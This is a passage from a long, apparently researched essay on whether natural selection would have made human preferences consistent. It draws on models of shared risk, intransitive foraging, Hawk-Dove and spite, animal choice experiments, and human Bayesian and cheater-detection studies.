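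The reversal depends on how the model treats time. The calculation above assumes that everyone reproduces at once, in separate generations. In 2013 the economists Robatto and Szentes analysed a population that reproduces continuously, with the same birth and death rates at every age. If shared conditions switch its growth rate between *r₁* and *r₂* and each lasts half the time, long-run growth is (*r₁* + *r₂*)/2, and people have no reason to avoid shared risk. Robson and Larry Samuelson later found that the difference generally returns once birth or death rates depend on age, although in some cases shared risk is the better kind. Since humans can't reproduce for roughly their first fifteen years, the models with age-dependent rates seem closer to the truth.

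Modern people show a slight aversion to shared risk. In an experiment by Oprea and Robalino, each subject stacked up to 50 boxes, and a laser fired at a random height. Subjects earned money for every box if the laser missed the stack and nothing if it hit, so someone indifferent to risk would stack 25. Playing alone, they stacked 19.5 on average. They took less risk when their choice also set the stacks of 30 other people facing the same laser. They were also more cautious when the others had chosen their own stacks and only the laser was shared, so a dislike of gambling for others can't fully explain the result. The extra caution vanished when the subject's stack hung from the ceiling, so that the subject tended to win when others lost. The effect of shared luck was statistically significant and about as large as the difference in caution between men and women.

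### Choices that go in circles

In a model that Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer published in 2007, the fittest animal has circular preferences, even though failures of transitivity look harder to reconcile with selection. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig give the model's numbers in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* The animal has to survive the winter. It can hold up to 40 units of energy, burns one per time step, and dies at zero. Patch A has no predators and offers a 0.50 chance per step of finding two units. Patch B offers a 0.55 chance of food and patch C a 0.75 chance, each with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death from a predator. When its reserves are between 15 and 38, the animal does best to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C.

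C beats B because it has more food for the same danger. A beats C but loses to B because the animal will face the same pair of patches again. If the other patch is C, the animal can stay in safety at A for now, because C would rebuild its reserves quickly in an emergency. If nothing limited its reserves, an animal that had 20 units and fed only at C would have about 3 chances in 10 billion of ever starving, compared with nearly 2% at B. When the choice is between A and B, the animal therefore has to start feeding at B long before its reserves are dangerously low.

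The second test of consistency, independence of irrelevant alternatives, can fail for a similar reason. Suppose a forager's camp will move in two days. She can spend both days collecting honey worth 8, or one day digging tubers worth 5. She chooses the honey. If she then learns of a berry patch that would take one day and yield 4, she should start with the tubers, because tubers and berries together are worth 9. Adding the berries reverses her first choice even though they are worth less than either of the other options.

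McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014), worked out a more general version, in which options may disappear or reappear. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, the result depends on the premises that the options available now indicate what will be available soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle than the others. A forager that maximizes its long-run rate of energy gain can then violate both tests. McNamara found the circular choices most exciting, because earlier models had required the animal's condition to change, as when the winter animal's reserves run down.

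These foragers may not be truly inconsistent. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a forum post about the 2014 result, points out that preferring A to B when more B is likely later does not commit anyone to always preferring A to B. In *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, Veit (2024) follows the philosopher Samir Okasha in judging the rationality of the strategy instead of the single choice. Veit gives the example of Bob, who goes through a conference buffet queue three times and takes a steak, then a salad, then sliced peaches. Bob seems to keep changing his mind only if we ignore what he has already eaten.

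This defence allows ancestral preferences to be consistent, but it also makes them harder to identify. An observer who sees the winter animal choose B over A can't infer its preference between them without also knowing its reserves and prospects. And if observers can add any detail to the description of an option, they can explain away every apparent contradiction, so no behaviour could disprove the claim that people were once consistent. Testing the claim requires a rule about which details count. Such a rule would surely include next month's food supply and exclude the order in which someone lists the options.

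Noise in the brain produces circles that this defence can't remove. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* (2016), studied a bias called selective integration, in which a person comparing two options gives less weight to whichever is worse on the feature she is considering at that moment. Imagine three campsites with scores for water, food and shelter:

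| Campsite | Water | Food | Shelter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Someone who added up the scores would be indifferent. Suppose instead that in each comparison she halves the lower score on every feature. A loses to B on water, so A's total becomes 0.5 + 2 + 3 = 5.5. B loses on food and shelter, so its total becomes 3 + 0.5 + 1 = 4.5, and A wins. By the same arithmetic B beats C and C beats A, each by 5.5 to 4.5, even though the original scores and the halving rule stay the same throughout.

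The bias helps when the brain adds random error after it has weighed the features. Suppose one campsite scores 3, 3 and 1 on three features and another scores 2, 2 and 2. The totals are 7 and 6, and a modest error could reverse their order. If the lower score on each feature is halved, the totals become 6.5 and 4, and the same error is much less likely to reverse them. The University of Oxford reports that in computer simulations the bias increased earnings when the decision process was noisy. Tsetsos and colleagues also found that people with more of this late error relied on the bias more.

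This is the most damaging result on consistency for the equilibrium claim. A stable climate would not have made neurons less noisy, so even people perfectly suited to their environment should sometimes have chosen A over B, B over C, and C over A. But these cycles would have occurred mainly among options of nearly equal value, where a wrong choice does little harm.

### Whether inconsistency costs anything

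The usual argument that evolution would select against circular preferences is the money pump. If someone who owns B prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader who owns A and C can charge her a little for each swap, from B to A, from A to C, and from C back to B. She ends up with B again and less money. If foragers lost food or tools in this way, selection would have favoured people with consistent preferences.

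Arkes and colleagues searched the literature for evidence that inconsistent preferences had harmed people. They found 107 articles on money pumps and intransitive choice, none of which showed a person being continually exploited. They also searched for work on preference reversals, in which people choose one lottery over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. A person might choose lottery A over lottery B but price A at $3 and B at $5. A trader could sell her B for $5, swap it for the A she prefers, and buy A back for $3, leaving her $2 poorer. Of 1,036 articles on such reversals, only four tested whether they cost anyone money. A search on independence of irrelevant alternatives found 200 publications, none of which demonstrated losses.

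Consistency may not go with accuracy or better results. One study asked 125 academics, most of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. The consistency of their estimates did not correlate with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In another study, with more than 800 participants, people who made inconsistent choices over time earned more on average than those who didn't. Perfect consistency would also take a lot of checking, since someone with 150 beliefs would have 11,175 pairs to compare.

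The equilibrium claim would lose one of its main theoretical supports if inconsistency did no harm, because selection would then not have removed it. The evidence doesn't show that inconsistency is harmless. Arkes and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is none, and researchers who assumed the harm was obvious would not have measured it. In the four studies that did test for harm, exploitation changed people's behaviour or reduced their losses. In one, 33% of choices were reversals at first and fewer than 5% after nine rounds of exploitation. In another, a group's reversals fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions. People apparently do lose by being inconsistent when someone takes advantage of it, and they learn quickly, so foragers who bartered with the same neighbours for years would have had time to learn too.

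Selection can also act on disadvantages too small for a laboratory to detect. If a habit reduces the number of offspring by 1%, the ratio of people who have it to people who don't will fall to less than a hundredth of its original value within 500 generations, or roughly 12,500 years. So selection should have removed inconsistencies that did steady harm and brought no benefit. It should have kept those that helped, like the winter animal's, and been slow to act on those that made almost no difference. The result would look much like the mild and patchy inconsistency of people today.

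### Why stable preferences need not agree

When people's choices affect one another, selection can favour opposing preferences even within a family. The biologist Robert Trivers explained in 1974 that this can happen because a mother is equally related to all her children, whereas a child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling. Suppose another year of nursing would raise a toddler's chance of survival by 10 percentage points and lower the next baby's by 15. Selection favours mothers who wean, because 15 is more than 10. It also favours toddlers who resist weaning, because a full sibling's loss counts half as much as the toddler's own gain, and half of 15 is 7.5, which is less than 10. If the next baby will have a different father, the loss counts as only 3.75, and the toddler should resist more strongly.

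Parents' reproductive interests can also conflict with each other. If a man and a woman could have children only with each other, their interests would be nearly the same, but they diverge once either can have children with someone else. Suppose a man could add 0.2 to his expected number of surviving children by spending a season feeding his family, or 0.3 by spending it courting another woman. Selection would then favour men who court other women, and it would also favour women who try to stop their partners from doing so.

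These conflicts can arise even if everyone inherits the same nature. Every mother who insisted on weaning her child once resisted being weaned herself, and everyone could carry the same rule about when to nurse and when to stop. The mother would still prefer to stop nursing when her toddler preferred to continue. Because these conflicts follow from how people reproduce, even a perfectly stable environment would not remove them.

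Selection can also maintain different types of people when a trait does better the rarer it is. The standard example is the Hawk-Dove game. Two people want a carcass worth 4 units of fitness. A Hawk fights for it, while a Dove shares with another Dove but gives way to a Hawk. When two Hawks meet, one gets the carcass and the other an injury that reduces its fitness by 10, so they average (4 − 10)/2 = −3. If 40% of people are Hawks, a Hawk averages 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2. A Dove averages 0.6 × 2, which is also 1.2. Hawks do better than Doves when they are rarer than this and worse when they are more common, so the population stays at 40% Hawks. The averages are the same if everyone is alike and fights 40% of the time. The model therefore shows that lasting differences in temperament are possible at equilibrium, but not that they must occur.

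In that game people inherit their behaviour directly. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, reviews models in which they inherit preferences and then choose for themselves. The test of stability comes from biology. Let *w(x, y)* be the fitness of someone who uses strategy *x* against someone who uses *y*, and let a small share ε of the population switch from *x* to *y*. Strategy *x* is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative *y* and every small enough ε,

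*(1−ε)w(x, x) + εw(x, y) > (1−ε)w(y, x) + εw(y, y)*

In words, once nearly everyone uses strategy *x*, the few who use any other have fewer offspring on average. Preferences are stable in the same sense if people who hold them have more offspring on average than any rare newcomers with different ones.

Alger shows that the stable preference need not be for one's own fitness, using an example of two people who fish in the same lake. If one puts in effort *x* and the other *y*, the first has fitness (10 − *y*/2)*x* − *x*², because each person's fishing leaves less for the other. Two people who each maximize their own fitness both choose an effort of 4 and get 16. A spiteful newcomer subtracts half of the other person's fitness from her own when she compares outcomes. Against someone with ordinary preferences, she fishes harder, at 4.52, and the other person cuts back to 3.87 because there is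 less left to catch. She gets 16.02, slightly more than the 16 that people with ordinary preferences get from each other, so spite spreads.

The spiteful type doesn't take over completely, because two spiteful people who meet get only 14.81 each, while an ordinary person who meets a spiteful one gets 14.98. If those were the only two types, the population would settle at about 13% spiteful. If people could also inherit milder degrees of spite, the same equations imply that selection would settle on a preference that subtracts a fifth of the other person's fitness from one's own. Everyone would then have the same preferences, but each person would get 15.6, which is less than when nobody was spiteful.

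This result depends on people being able to see each other's preferences. If the rival didn't know about the newcomer's spite, he would keep fishing at 4, she would choose 4.5, and she would get 15.75, less than she could have had. People in a small camp who have known each other since childhood can probably see each other's preferences better than people in most modern settings can. The result also depends on the task. If each person's effort made the other's more productive, as in a communal hunt, people who cared somewhat about their partner's success would do better by the same method. Foragers both competed and cooperated, so neither calculation alone shows which preferences they would have had.

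Even a single task can have more than one stable outcome. In the stag hunt, a hunter who goes after hares gets a sure payoff of 1, while two who hunt a stag together get, say, 3 each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. When everyone hunts the same animal, anyone who switches to the other does worse. Two neighbouring valleys with the same animals could therefore settle on opposite customs and keep them indefinitely. People within each valley would agree with one another, but their environment would not determine which custom they agreed on.

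Where environments differ or vary, selection can favour flexible preferences. Robson and Robalino write that it doesn't force everyone into "a straitjacket of identical preferences". They show that people who adjust their attitude to risk will multiply faster than people who don't, provided something signals which conditions they face. Suppose caution yields 1.2 surviving children per person in good generations and 0.8 in bad ones, while boldness yields an average of 1 in both, and good and bad generations are equally common. In the long run, a population that is always cautious shrinks by about 2% a generation, one that is always bold stays the same size, and one that is cautious in good generations and bold in bad ones grows by about 9.5%.

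People might also have inherited different rules that happened to work equally well. Houston, McNamara and Steer argue in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* that several rules may perform well in the environment where they evolved but differently in a new one. As with Alexander's train lines, ancestral people could then have behaved alike while following different rules.

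The human ability to work out what other people want is some evidence that our ancestors wanted different things. In a 1997 experiment, toddlers watched an adult show disgust at one food and pleasure at another, then could offer her either one. At 14 months they offered the food they liked themselves, and at 18 months the one she had liked, even when it was not their favourite. Robson and Robalino argue that learning other people's preferences from their choices gave an evolutionary advantage. That advantage would have been much smaller if everyone had wanted the same things. But even people with identical tastes want different things when one is hungry and the other is tired, so the ability doesn't show how much our ancestors' lasting values differed.

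### Whether there is a single thing to maximize

Most of these models assume that selection produces individuals who act as if they were maximizing their fitness, or something close to it. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, notes that this idea is widespread in some areas of biology but has a bad reputation in population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene frequencies change. The models above mostly avoid the difficulty by assuming very large populations, often without sexes, in which offspring inherit a parent's preferences exactly.

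Fitness may not rank types in a single order. If one strain of an organism outgrows a reference strain by 5% and a second outgrows the same reference by 3%, the first should outgrow the second by 2%. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* reports that several combinations of strains did not fit this pattern, typically missing by around 20 percentage points in either direction, because how well a strain grew depended on which others were present. The strains had no preferences, and growth in a laboratory is far simpler than human life. But if human fitness also depends on who else is around, as it does in the fishing and carcass examples, then preferences that perfectly tracked fitness could be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

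## What animal choice experiments show

Other animals have no markets, schools or advertising, so their choices are evidence of what natural selection produces without these influences. If a good fit between a species and its environment makes preferences consistent, animals should choose consistently too. Most experiments take place in laboratories, however, outside the animals' natural conditions, so an odd choice may only reflect an unfamiliar task.

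*Ecological rationality* (De Petrillo and Rosati, 2019) describes a 2001 experiment that gave blue jays two versions of one problem. In the standard laboratory version, a jay chose between a little food soon and more food later, and often took the smaller amount even when waiting would have brought it more overall. In the other version, the jay decided whether to stay at a patch of food or leave, as it would in the wild, and it did much better at maximizing its long-run intake. The jays apparently follow a simple rule of taking whatever brings food soonest. A rule like this may explain why every species tested so far overvalues immediate rewards to some extent. That pattern doesn't fit the steady discounting that Robson and Robalino derive.

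### Flies and worms

Some of the best evidence of consistency comes from fruit flies. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which single males chose between females from two inbred lines at a time. There were ten lines, each made up of genetically identical flies. The experiment covered all 45 pairs of lines, and so all 120 possible groups of three. In 95% of these groups, the males' choices fit a single ranking of the three lines, compared with the 75% expected by chance. For males from an unrelated strain the figure was 99%, and the two strains had similar preferences.

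The males also tended to mate with the females that produced the most offspring, though only if the analysis leaves out one very fertile but unattractive line. Mating depended partly on the females, and after a statistical correction for how readily they mated, the share of consistent groups fell to 88% and the link with offspring disappeared. Because each male chose only once, the ranking describes the population as a whole. The majority's choices can put three lines in a consistent order even if some males, tested repeatedly, would show circular preferences.

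Roundworms choose less consistently. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019), Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues put 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish and counted how many crawled to each of two attractive smells or salts. In more than 85% of pairings, the worms preferred whichever substance attracted them more strongly on its own. But they preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole.

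The worms failed the other test of consistency with the same three odours. Given only isoamyl alcohol and diacetyl, about twice as many worms went to isoamyl alcohol. When researchers added trimethylthiazole, only about 10% of the worms chose it, but twice as many now went to diacetyl as to isoamyl alcohol.

A group's choices can be circular even if each member ranks the options consistently, because a different majority may win each comparison. Iwanir and colleagues checked for this by retesting the few worms that had chosen trimethylthiazole over diacetyl, and most switched to diacetyl. The cause seems to lie in a single pair of sensory neurons that respond to both odours. A background smell of diacetyl made trimethylthiazole repulsive, but a background of trimethylthiazole didn't make diacetyl less attractive.

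Circles were rare in both species, although the titles of the two papers call the flies rational and the worms irrational. In the flies, circles made up 1 to 5% of the groups of three. In the worms, they made up 3% of the 243 sets of three different substances that Iwanir and colleagues could classify reliably. The fly circles may be due to chance, but repeated tests confirmed the worms' circle with the three odours. The doses used with the worms may not occur in nature, so it isn't clear how often a wild worm would meet such a combination.

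### Hunger

Some apparent inconsistencies disappear when the experimenter accounts for the animal's hunger. In a 1980 experiment that De Petrillo and Rosati describe, small birds called yellow-eyed juncos chose between a feeder with a fixed number of seeds and one with a variable number. They preferred the fixed number after an hour without food and the variable number after four hours. A bird close to starvation may need more seeds than the fixed number provides.

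Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, suspected that hunger was distorting experiments on irrelevant alternatives. Experimenters can't describe the options to an animal as they can to a person, so the animal has to learn them by trying them many times. If one set of options provides more food, the animals trained on it will be less hungry when they choose.

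Researchers offered starlings a choice between a larger meal after a longer wait and a smaller meal sooner, with the same amount of food per second of waiting. A third option, the decoy, gave half as much per second as either. The decoy came in either large or small portions, so birds trained with the large portions ate more over a session. These birds showed a weaker preference for the larger, later meal, as if the decoy had changed their tastes. Extra food had the same effect on starlings that never saw a decoy. When the researchers fed the birds so that both groups ate equally, the decoy's effect disappeared.

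With only six birds in each decoy group, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, this is a better answer to apparent inconsistency than redescribing the options afterwards, because Schuck-Paim and colleagues identified the detail that mattered and then removed it. They also reinterpret an earlier study of grey jays, in which birds that had been choosing between poorer options later took more risk to get three raisins instead of one. Those jays had stored about 25 raisins each, and the others 62, so they may have needed food more. This explanation is a conjecture, and it could be made to fit opposite results, since hunger has made animals more patient in some experiments and less patient in others.

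Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim that hunger explains every case. It can't easily explain the worms' choices, because the worms had all gone without food for about an hour, needed no training, and got nothing to eat for choosing one odour over another.

### Monkeys with money

For *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006) taught captive capuchin monkeys to trade metal discs for food. The monkeys had never traded before, so they couldn't have learned human-like habits from earlier trading.

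Three monkeys first divided 12 discs between apple and another food that they liked about equally. The experimenters then doubled the amount of apple each disc would buy and cut the budget to nine or ten discs, so that each monkey could still afford roughly what it had bought before. A consistent chooser should now buy at least as much apple, because it could have afforded the combinations with less apple earlier and had turned them down. All three monkeys passed. But one of them spent half its discs on apple both before and after the change, as a monkey that ignored prices and picked a trader at random would have done. Its purchases still rose from about six pieces to nine, because each disc bought twice as much apple.

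Five monkeys then chose between traders who sometimes added or removed a piece of apple before handing over the food. A trader who gave one or two pieces was equally likely to give either amount.

| First trader | Second trader | Trades with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Shows 1, gives 1 | Shows 2, gives 1 or 2 | 13% |
| Shows 1, gives 1 or 2 | Shows 2, gives 1 or 2 | 71% |
| Shows 1, gives 1 | Shows 2, gives 1 | 79% |

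The monkeys sensibly preferred more food in the first comparison. In the other two, both traders gave the same amount on average, yet the monkeys avoided the one who sometimes or always gave less than he showed. Chen and colleagues also infer loss aversion, meaning that a loss matters more than an equal gain. The second comparison set a 50% chance of a loss against a 50% chance of a gain, and the third set a certain loss against no change. If the monkeys reacted more strongly in the third, then a whole loss outweighs half a loss plus half a gain, so a loss must outweigh a gain. This inference depends on the difference between 79% in the third comparison and 71% in the second, which is statistically significant only when the five monkeys' results are pooled.

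Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) ran three experiments with monkeys and humans and attributed Chen and colleagues' results to delay instead. Removing a piece of apple takes time, and animals dislike waiting. This explanation fits the third comparison well but the second less obviously, because both traders in the second altered the portion half the time.

In a later experiment with the same five monkeys, Lakshminaryanan, Chen and Santos (2008), in *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys*, gave each monkey one of two foods it liked equally and offered to trade it for the other. The monkeys demanded far more than an equal treat in return, even after the researchers allowed for the time and effort of trading, so delay doesn't seem to explain the result. This reluctance to trade is the endowment effect, which Friedman traces to the distant human past.

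Capuchins can also fail to value extra food. In *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys*, D'Onofrio, Gastaldi and Addessi (2025) offered 12 capuchins a choice between a favourite food alone and the same food plus a less preferred one. As a group, they preferred the larger option. But when they liked the added food much less and the next trial came after 10 seconds, eight of the 12 showed no clear preference. With 30 seconds between trials, the number fell to five. When trials follow quickly, a monkey may do better to skip the less preferred food and get to the next trial sooner, so indifference may be sensible here.

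Mild preferences in the experiment were also much less stable than strong ones. The researchers had chosen pairs of foods in which each monkey mildly preferred one, taking it 65 to 75% of the time. In later checks with 10 seconds between trials, three of the 12 monkeys had become indifferent and four had reversed their preference.

Captivity can't be the whole explanation for such results. In *When Less Is More*, Kralik, Xu and colleagues (2012) found that rhesus monkeys preferred a good food alone to the same food with a lesser one added, even though they would eat the lesser food on its own. The monkeys showed this preference both in the laboratory and in the field.

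### Whether people are less consistent than animals

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argued in 2013 that humans break the rules of consistent choice more often than other animals do because human thought is more complex and takes in more of the context of a choice. Schuck-Paim and colleagues give the example of a guest who takes a mango from a basket of many mangoes and one apple, but takes an apple when there are equal numbers of both. The guest likes apples better but thinks it rude to take the last one. A monkey that liked apples better would presumably take one from either basket.

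Human choices also carry symbolic meaning. For example, people often like a product more when they know it is expensive. In the four experiments of *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects*, capuchins learned which ice, gelatin or cereal cost more, but didn't come to prefer it. Finally, people have desires about their own desires, like a smoker who wishes he didn't want to smoke. The elderly !Kung man who asked Richard Lee for a blanket may have been similarly torn between generosity and wanting something for himself.

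Zilhão, in *Cognition and Rationality*, replies that animals are no more consistent than people. Stanovich's argument assumes that selection normally makes animals consistent and that human complexity disrupts this. Zilhão rejects the first assumption because choices that maximize fitness can look inconsistent in any species, as in the model of the winter animal. Researchers can often make animals' choices count as consistent by redescribing the options, but they can do the same for people. For example, the guest with the mango is consistent if "the last apple" counts as a different option from "an apple".

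The same problem affects one of the experiments that seem to favour Stanovich. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a reward, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. Zilhão reports that chimpanzees accepted almost any offer above zero, whereas people often reject low offers as unfair. The chimpanzees were better at maximizing food, but a person who always prefers nothing to an insulting share is not being inconsistent.

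The worms are more direct evidence against Stanovich, since they have only 302 neurons and still make circular choices. He could answer that they rarely do. But it is hard to compare how often people and animals are inconsistent, because the experiments differ so much. As *The description–experience gap* points out, monkeys have no language and must learn their options from repeated outcomes, while people often choose from a written description. Chen and colleagues counted only the choices their capuchins made after the animals' behaviour had stabilised. People given as much practice might also look more consistent.

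If Stanovich is right, inconsistency began with human culture, well before abundance, and the equilibrium claim dates the period of consistency too late. Early humans already had language and norms. Even if language is only about 50,000 years old, as *Choice-Preference Divergence* assumes, it is far older than farming. A forager dividing a carcass had to think about whom he owed, who was watching and what each cut meant, and all of these could change his choice without changing how much he liked the meat. Modern life has probably added more symbols and conflicting standards, so people may have become less consistent since then.

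### From monkeys to human ancestors

Chen and colleagues suggest that humans and capuchins inherited loss aversion from a common ancestor that lived more than 30 million years ago. If so, the bias is much older than our species, and no human population was ever free of it. If similar biases instead evolved separately in the two lineages, that would also weaken the equilibrium claim, since selection would have produced the same inconsistency twice. The capuchin results are weaker evidence against the claim if the bias is a dislike of delay, as Silberberg and colleagues argue.

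Separate evolution can produce similar preferences. De Petrillo and Rosati report that most of the 28 species in one review avoided risk when choosing food, but that chimpanzees and capuchins seek risk and are unusually patient. The two are only distantly related, but both hunt and work hard to extract hidden food. This supports the idea that preferences adapt to a species' way of life. It also makes it risky to infer what early humans preferred from any one living relative, because early humans lived differently from either species.

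Nearly all these experiments concern food or mates, and an animal's choice between two foods is very weak evidence about values in the sense of lasting standards. We can't infer from it whether early humans agreed about when to share meat or whom to punish. Even the simple preferences were not always shared. Chen and colleagues studied three capuchins that lived in one group. They needed a food that each monkey liked about as much as apple, and had to use gelatin for two of them and grapes for the third.

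## Whether people reason and choose better in ancestral conditions

Blue jays chose poorly in a standard laboratory test but much better when the choice took the form it has in the wild. Some evolutionary psychologists think the same is true of people. Much of the evidence for human irrationality comes from students answering written puzzles, and a mind that evolved among foragers might do badly on those but well on the problems foragers faced. If so, people's biases should shrink when a task, or a whole way of life, is closer to ancestral conditions.

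Haselton, Bryant and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive rationality*, attribute some apparent biases to heuristics, simple rules of thumb that usually work, and others to a tendency to make the less harmful of two possible mistakes. They regard the rest as artefacts of experiments that use unnatural forms of a problem or the wrong standard for judging answers. They accept that the mind has real flaws, much as each eye has a blind spot, but expect these to be rare or minor. By "adaptively rational" they mean well designed for problems our ancestors faced repeatedly, which is biological rationality applied to thinking. An adaptively rational mind could still break the rules of consistent choice.

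### Percentages and counts

The best-known experiments use a problem about medical tests. A woman of forty has a routine mammogram, an X-ray that screens for breast cancer, and the result is positive. The probability that a woman in her position has cancer is 1%. If she has it, the probability of a positive result is 80%, and if she doesn't, it is 9.6%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives her chance of having cancer:

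*(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078*

The answer is about 8%, but when a researcher put this problem to 100 physicians, 95 of them estimated between 70% and 80%.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, imagine an old physician in a society without writing. She has seen 1,000 people in her career, and 10 of them had a certain disease. Eight of those 10 had a telltale symptom, and so did 95 of the 990 healthy people. When a new patient arrives with the symptom, she needs only the number of people who had both the symptom and the disease, and the number who had the symptom:

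*8 / (8 + 95) = 0.078*

She doesn't have to remember how rare the disease is, because the eight cases she has seen already reflect its rarity. Percentages came into common use only in the nineteenth century. Before then, people learned about risks much as other animals do, by coming across cases one at a time. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that any evolved ability to reason about probability would work on counts of cases.

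Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 Bayesian problems, each in two versions, one with probabilities and one with counts. An answer was scored as correct only if both the number and the student's written working followed Bayes' theorem. With probabilities, students got 16% or 28% of answers right, depending on how many steps the calculation took. With counts, they got 46% or 50% right. Cosmides and Tooby (1996) defended the same idea in *Are humans good intuitive statisticians after all?*, and their subjects also reasoned better about frequencies than about the probability of a single event. Counts also helped physicians, who got 46% of answers to diagnostic problems right with them in a later study by Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999).

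These tests measure beliefs, but false beliefs can make preferences inconsistent. Suppose a woman would accept a painful biopsy if her chance of cancer were above 20%. If her doctor gives her percentages, she may conclude that the chance is 75% and agree. If he gives her counts, she may work out that it is 8% and refuse. Her choice then depends on how the doctor presents the same medical facts. People who learned only from counts would not have this particular inconsistency.

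However, counts may help because they make the arithmetic easier, which has nothing to do with ancestors. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage tested this in a second study, with 15 students. Half of the problems gave the chances of a single case, and half gave percentages of a group, such as "80% of women with breast cancer". Percentages of a group are frequencies, but they need the same long calculation as probabilities. Students found the Bayesian solution 66 times with single-case probabilities and 60 times with group percentages. The benefit seems to come from whole numbers that already take the rarity of the disease into account, and these would help any reasoner, whatever its evolutionary history.

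Some psychologists therefore prefer a "nested sets" account, on which counts let people see that the eight sick patients are a subset of the 103 with the symptom, and then work out the answer by deliberate analysis. *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, by Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, compares this with the evolutionary account, on which people process counts easily and automatically. It reports that differences in how individuals think predict who reasons correctly, which fits deliberate analysis better than an automatic ability everyone shares. Chapman and Liu's *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (2009) surveyed 342 college students and found that counts helped mainly those who were good with numbers, whereas an ability that evolved in foragers shouldn't depend on a good mathematics education.

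The benefit is also smaller than the early results suggested. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, combined twenty years of experiments. On average, 4% of people solved a problem when it was stated in probabilities, and 24% did when it was stated in counts. The evolutionary account predicts an improvement, but about three quarters of people still failed in the supposedly natural format.

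A defender could reply that a written problem with counts is hardly more ancestral than one with percentages. The old physician met the 95 healthy people with the symptom over many years rather than reading about them, and people who learn well from experience may still find a written problem hard. This reply is fair, but it means that the written experiments provide little evidence about foragers either way.

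Experience can also mislead people when the cases they encounter are unrepresentative. Suppose a healer hears mostly about the sick, and so sees 100 people with a disease and 100 without it. If about 80 of the first group and 10 of the second have a certain symptom, she will conclude that a patient with the symptom has an 89% chance of being ill. Her arithmetic is right, but her estimate is too high because the disease is rarer in the population than in her sample. People in small camps who heard about every snakebite but few of the harmless encounters with snakes could have made the same mistake.

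### Detecting cheaters

Cosmides and Tooby also argue that people have a specialised ability to detect cheats. They reason that when people exchange help, those who take it and give nothing back will do better than everyone else, unless others can identify them and stop helping them. Natural selection should therefore have made people good at noticing when someone takes a benefit without meeting its conditions.

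The usual test is a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. A person has to decide which of four cards could break a rule of the form "if P, then Q". For example, the rule might be "if there is a green butterfly in the top picture, then there is a red flower in the bottom picture". Each card has one picture covered, and the four visible pictures are a green butterfly, a butterfly of another colour, a red flower and a flower of another colour. The green butterfly needs checking, because the flower under it might not be red. So does the flower that isn't red, because it might be with a green butterfly. The other two cards can't break the rule. Usually 5 to 30% of people choose exactly the right two cards, but 65 to 80% do so when the rule sets a condition for receiving a benefit and breaking it means cheating.

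Nearly all the early subjects came from rich, literate societies. In *Cross-cultural evidence of cognitive adaptations for social exchange among the Shiwiar*, Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides (2002) gave the test to 21 Shiwiar villagers, aged 16 to about 60, in the Ecuadorian Amazon. The Shiwiar hunt, fish, forage and garden, and these villagers had little contact with outsiders. They heard the instructions in their own language from a cassette tape. Because the villagers didn't read, the researchers used photographs behind small cardboard doors and asked about one card at a time.

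Besides the butterfly rule, the subjects heard two rules about benefits. One came from a story in which mongongo nuts are an aphrodisiac and a chest tattoo marks a married person: "If you eat mongongo nut, then you must have a tattoo on your chest." In the other, a motorboat owner offered the use of the boat to anyone who brought the owner a basket of fish after a fishing trip.

The motorboat rule can show whether people are reasoning logically or looking for cheats. Logically, the boat's owner breaks the rule if someone gives fish and doesn't get the boat. But a person looking for people who cheat the owner should check whoever used the boat and whoever gave no fish, which is the wrong answer in logic.

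| Rule | Chose the first relevant card | Chose the second relevant card | Chose those two and no others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly and flower | 86% | 52% | 14% |
| Nut and tattoo | 86% | 86% | 33% |
| Fish and motorboat | 86% | 81% | 48% |

For the motorboat rule, the relevant cards in the table are the two that could expose a cheat. Nearly half of the Shiwiar chose exactly those two, while nobody made the corresponding choice for the butterfly rule. Harvard students had chosen each card that could expose a cheat 75 to 92% of the time, and on average the two groups differed by one percentage point.

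The match is close only when each card is scored separately. The Shiwiar also turned over cards that couldn't reveal a cheater, so they gave perfect answers less often than the 65 to 80% typical elsewhere. Sugiyama and colleagues attribute the extra choices to curiosity, since people with no experience of tests have no reason to ignore an interesting card. With so few subjects, the contrast between the nut rule and the butterfly rule narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers couldn't enlarge the sample because they had already tested every willing person in the village.

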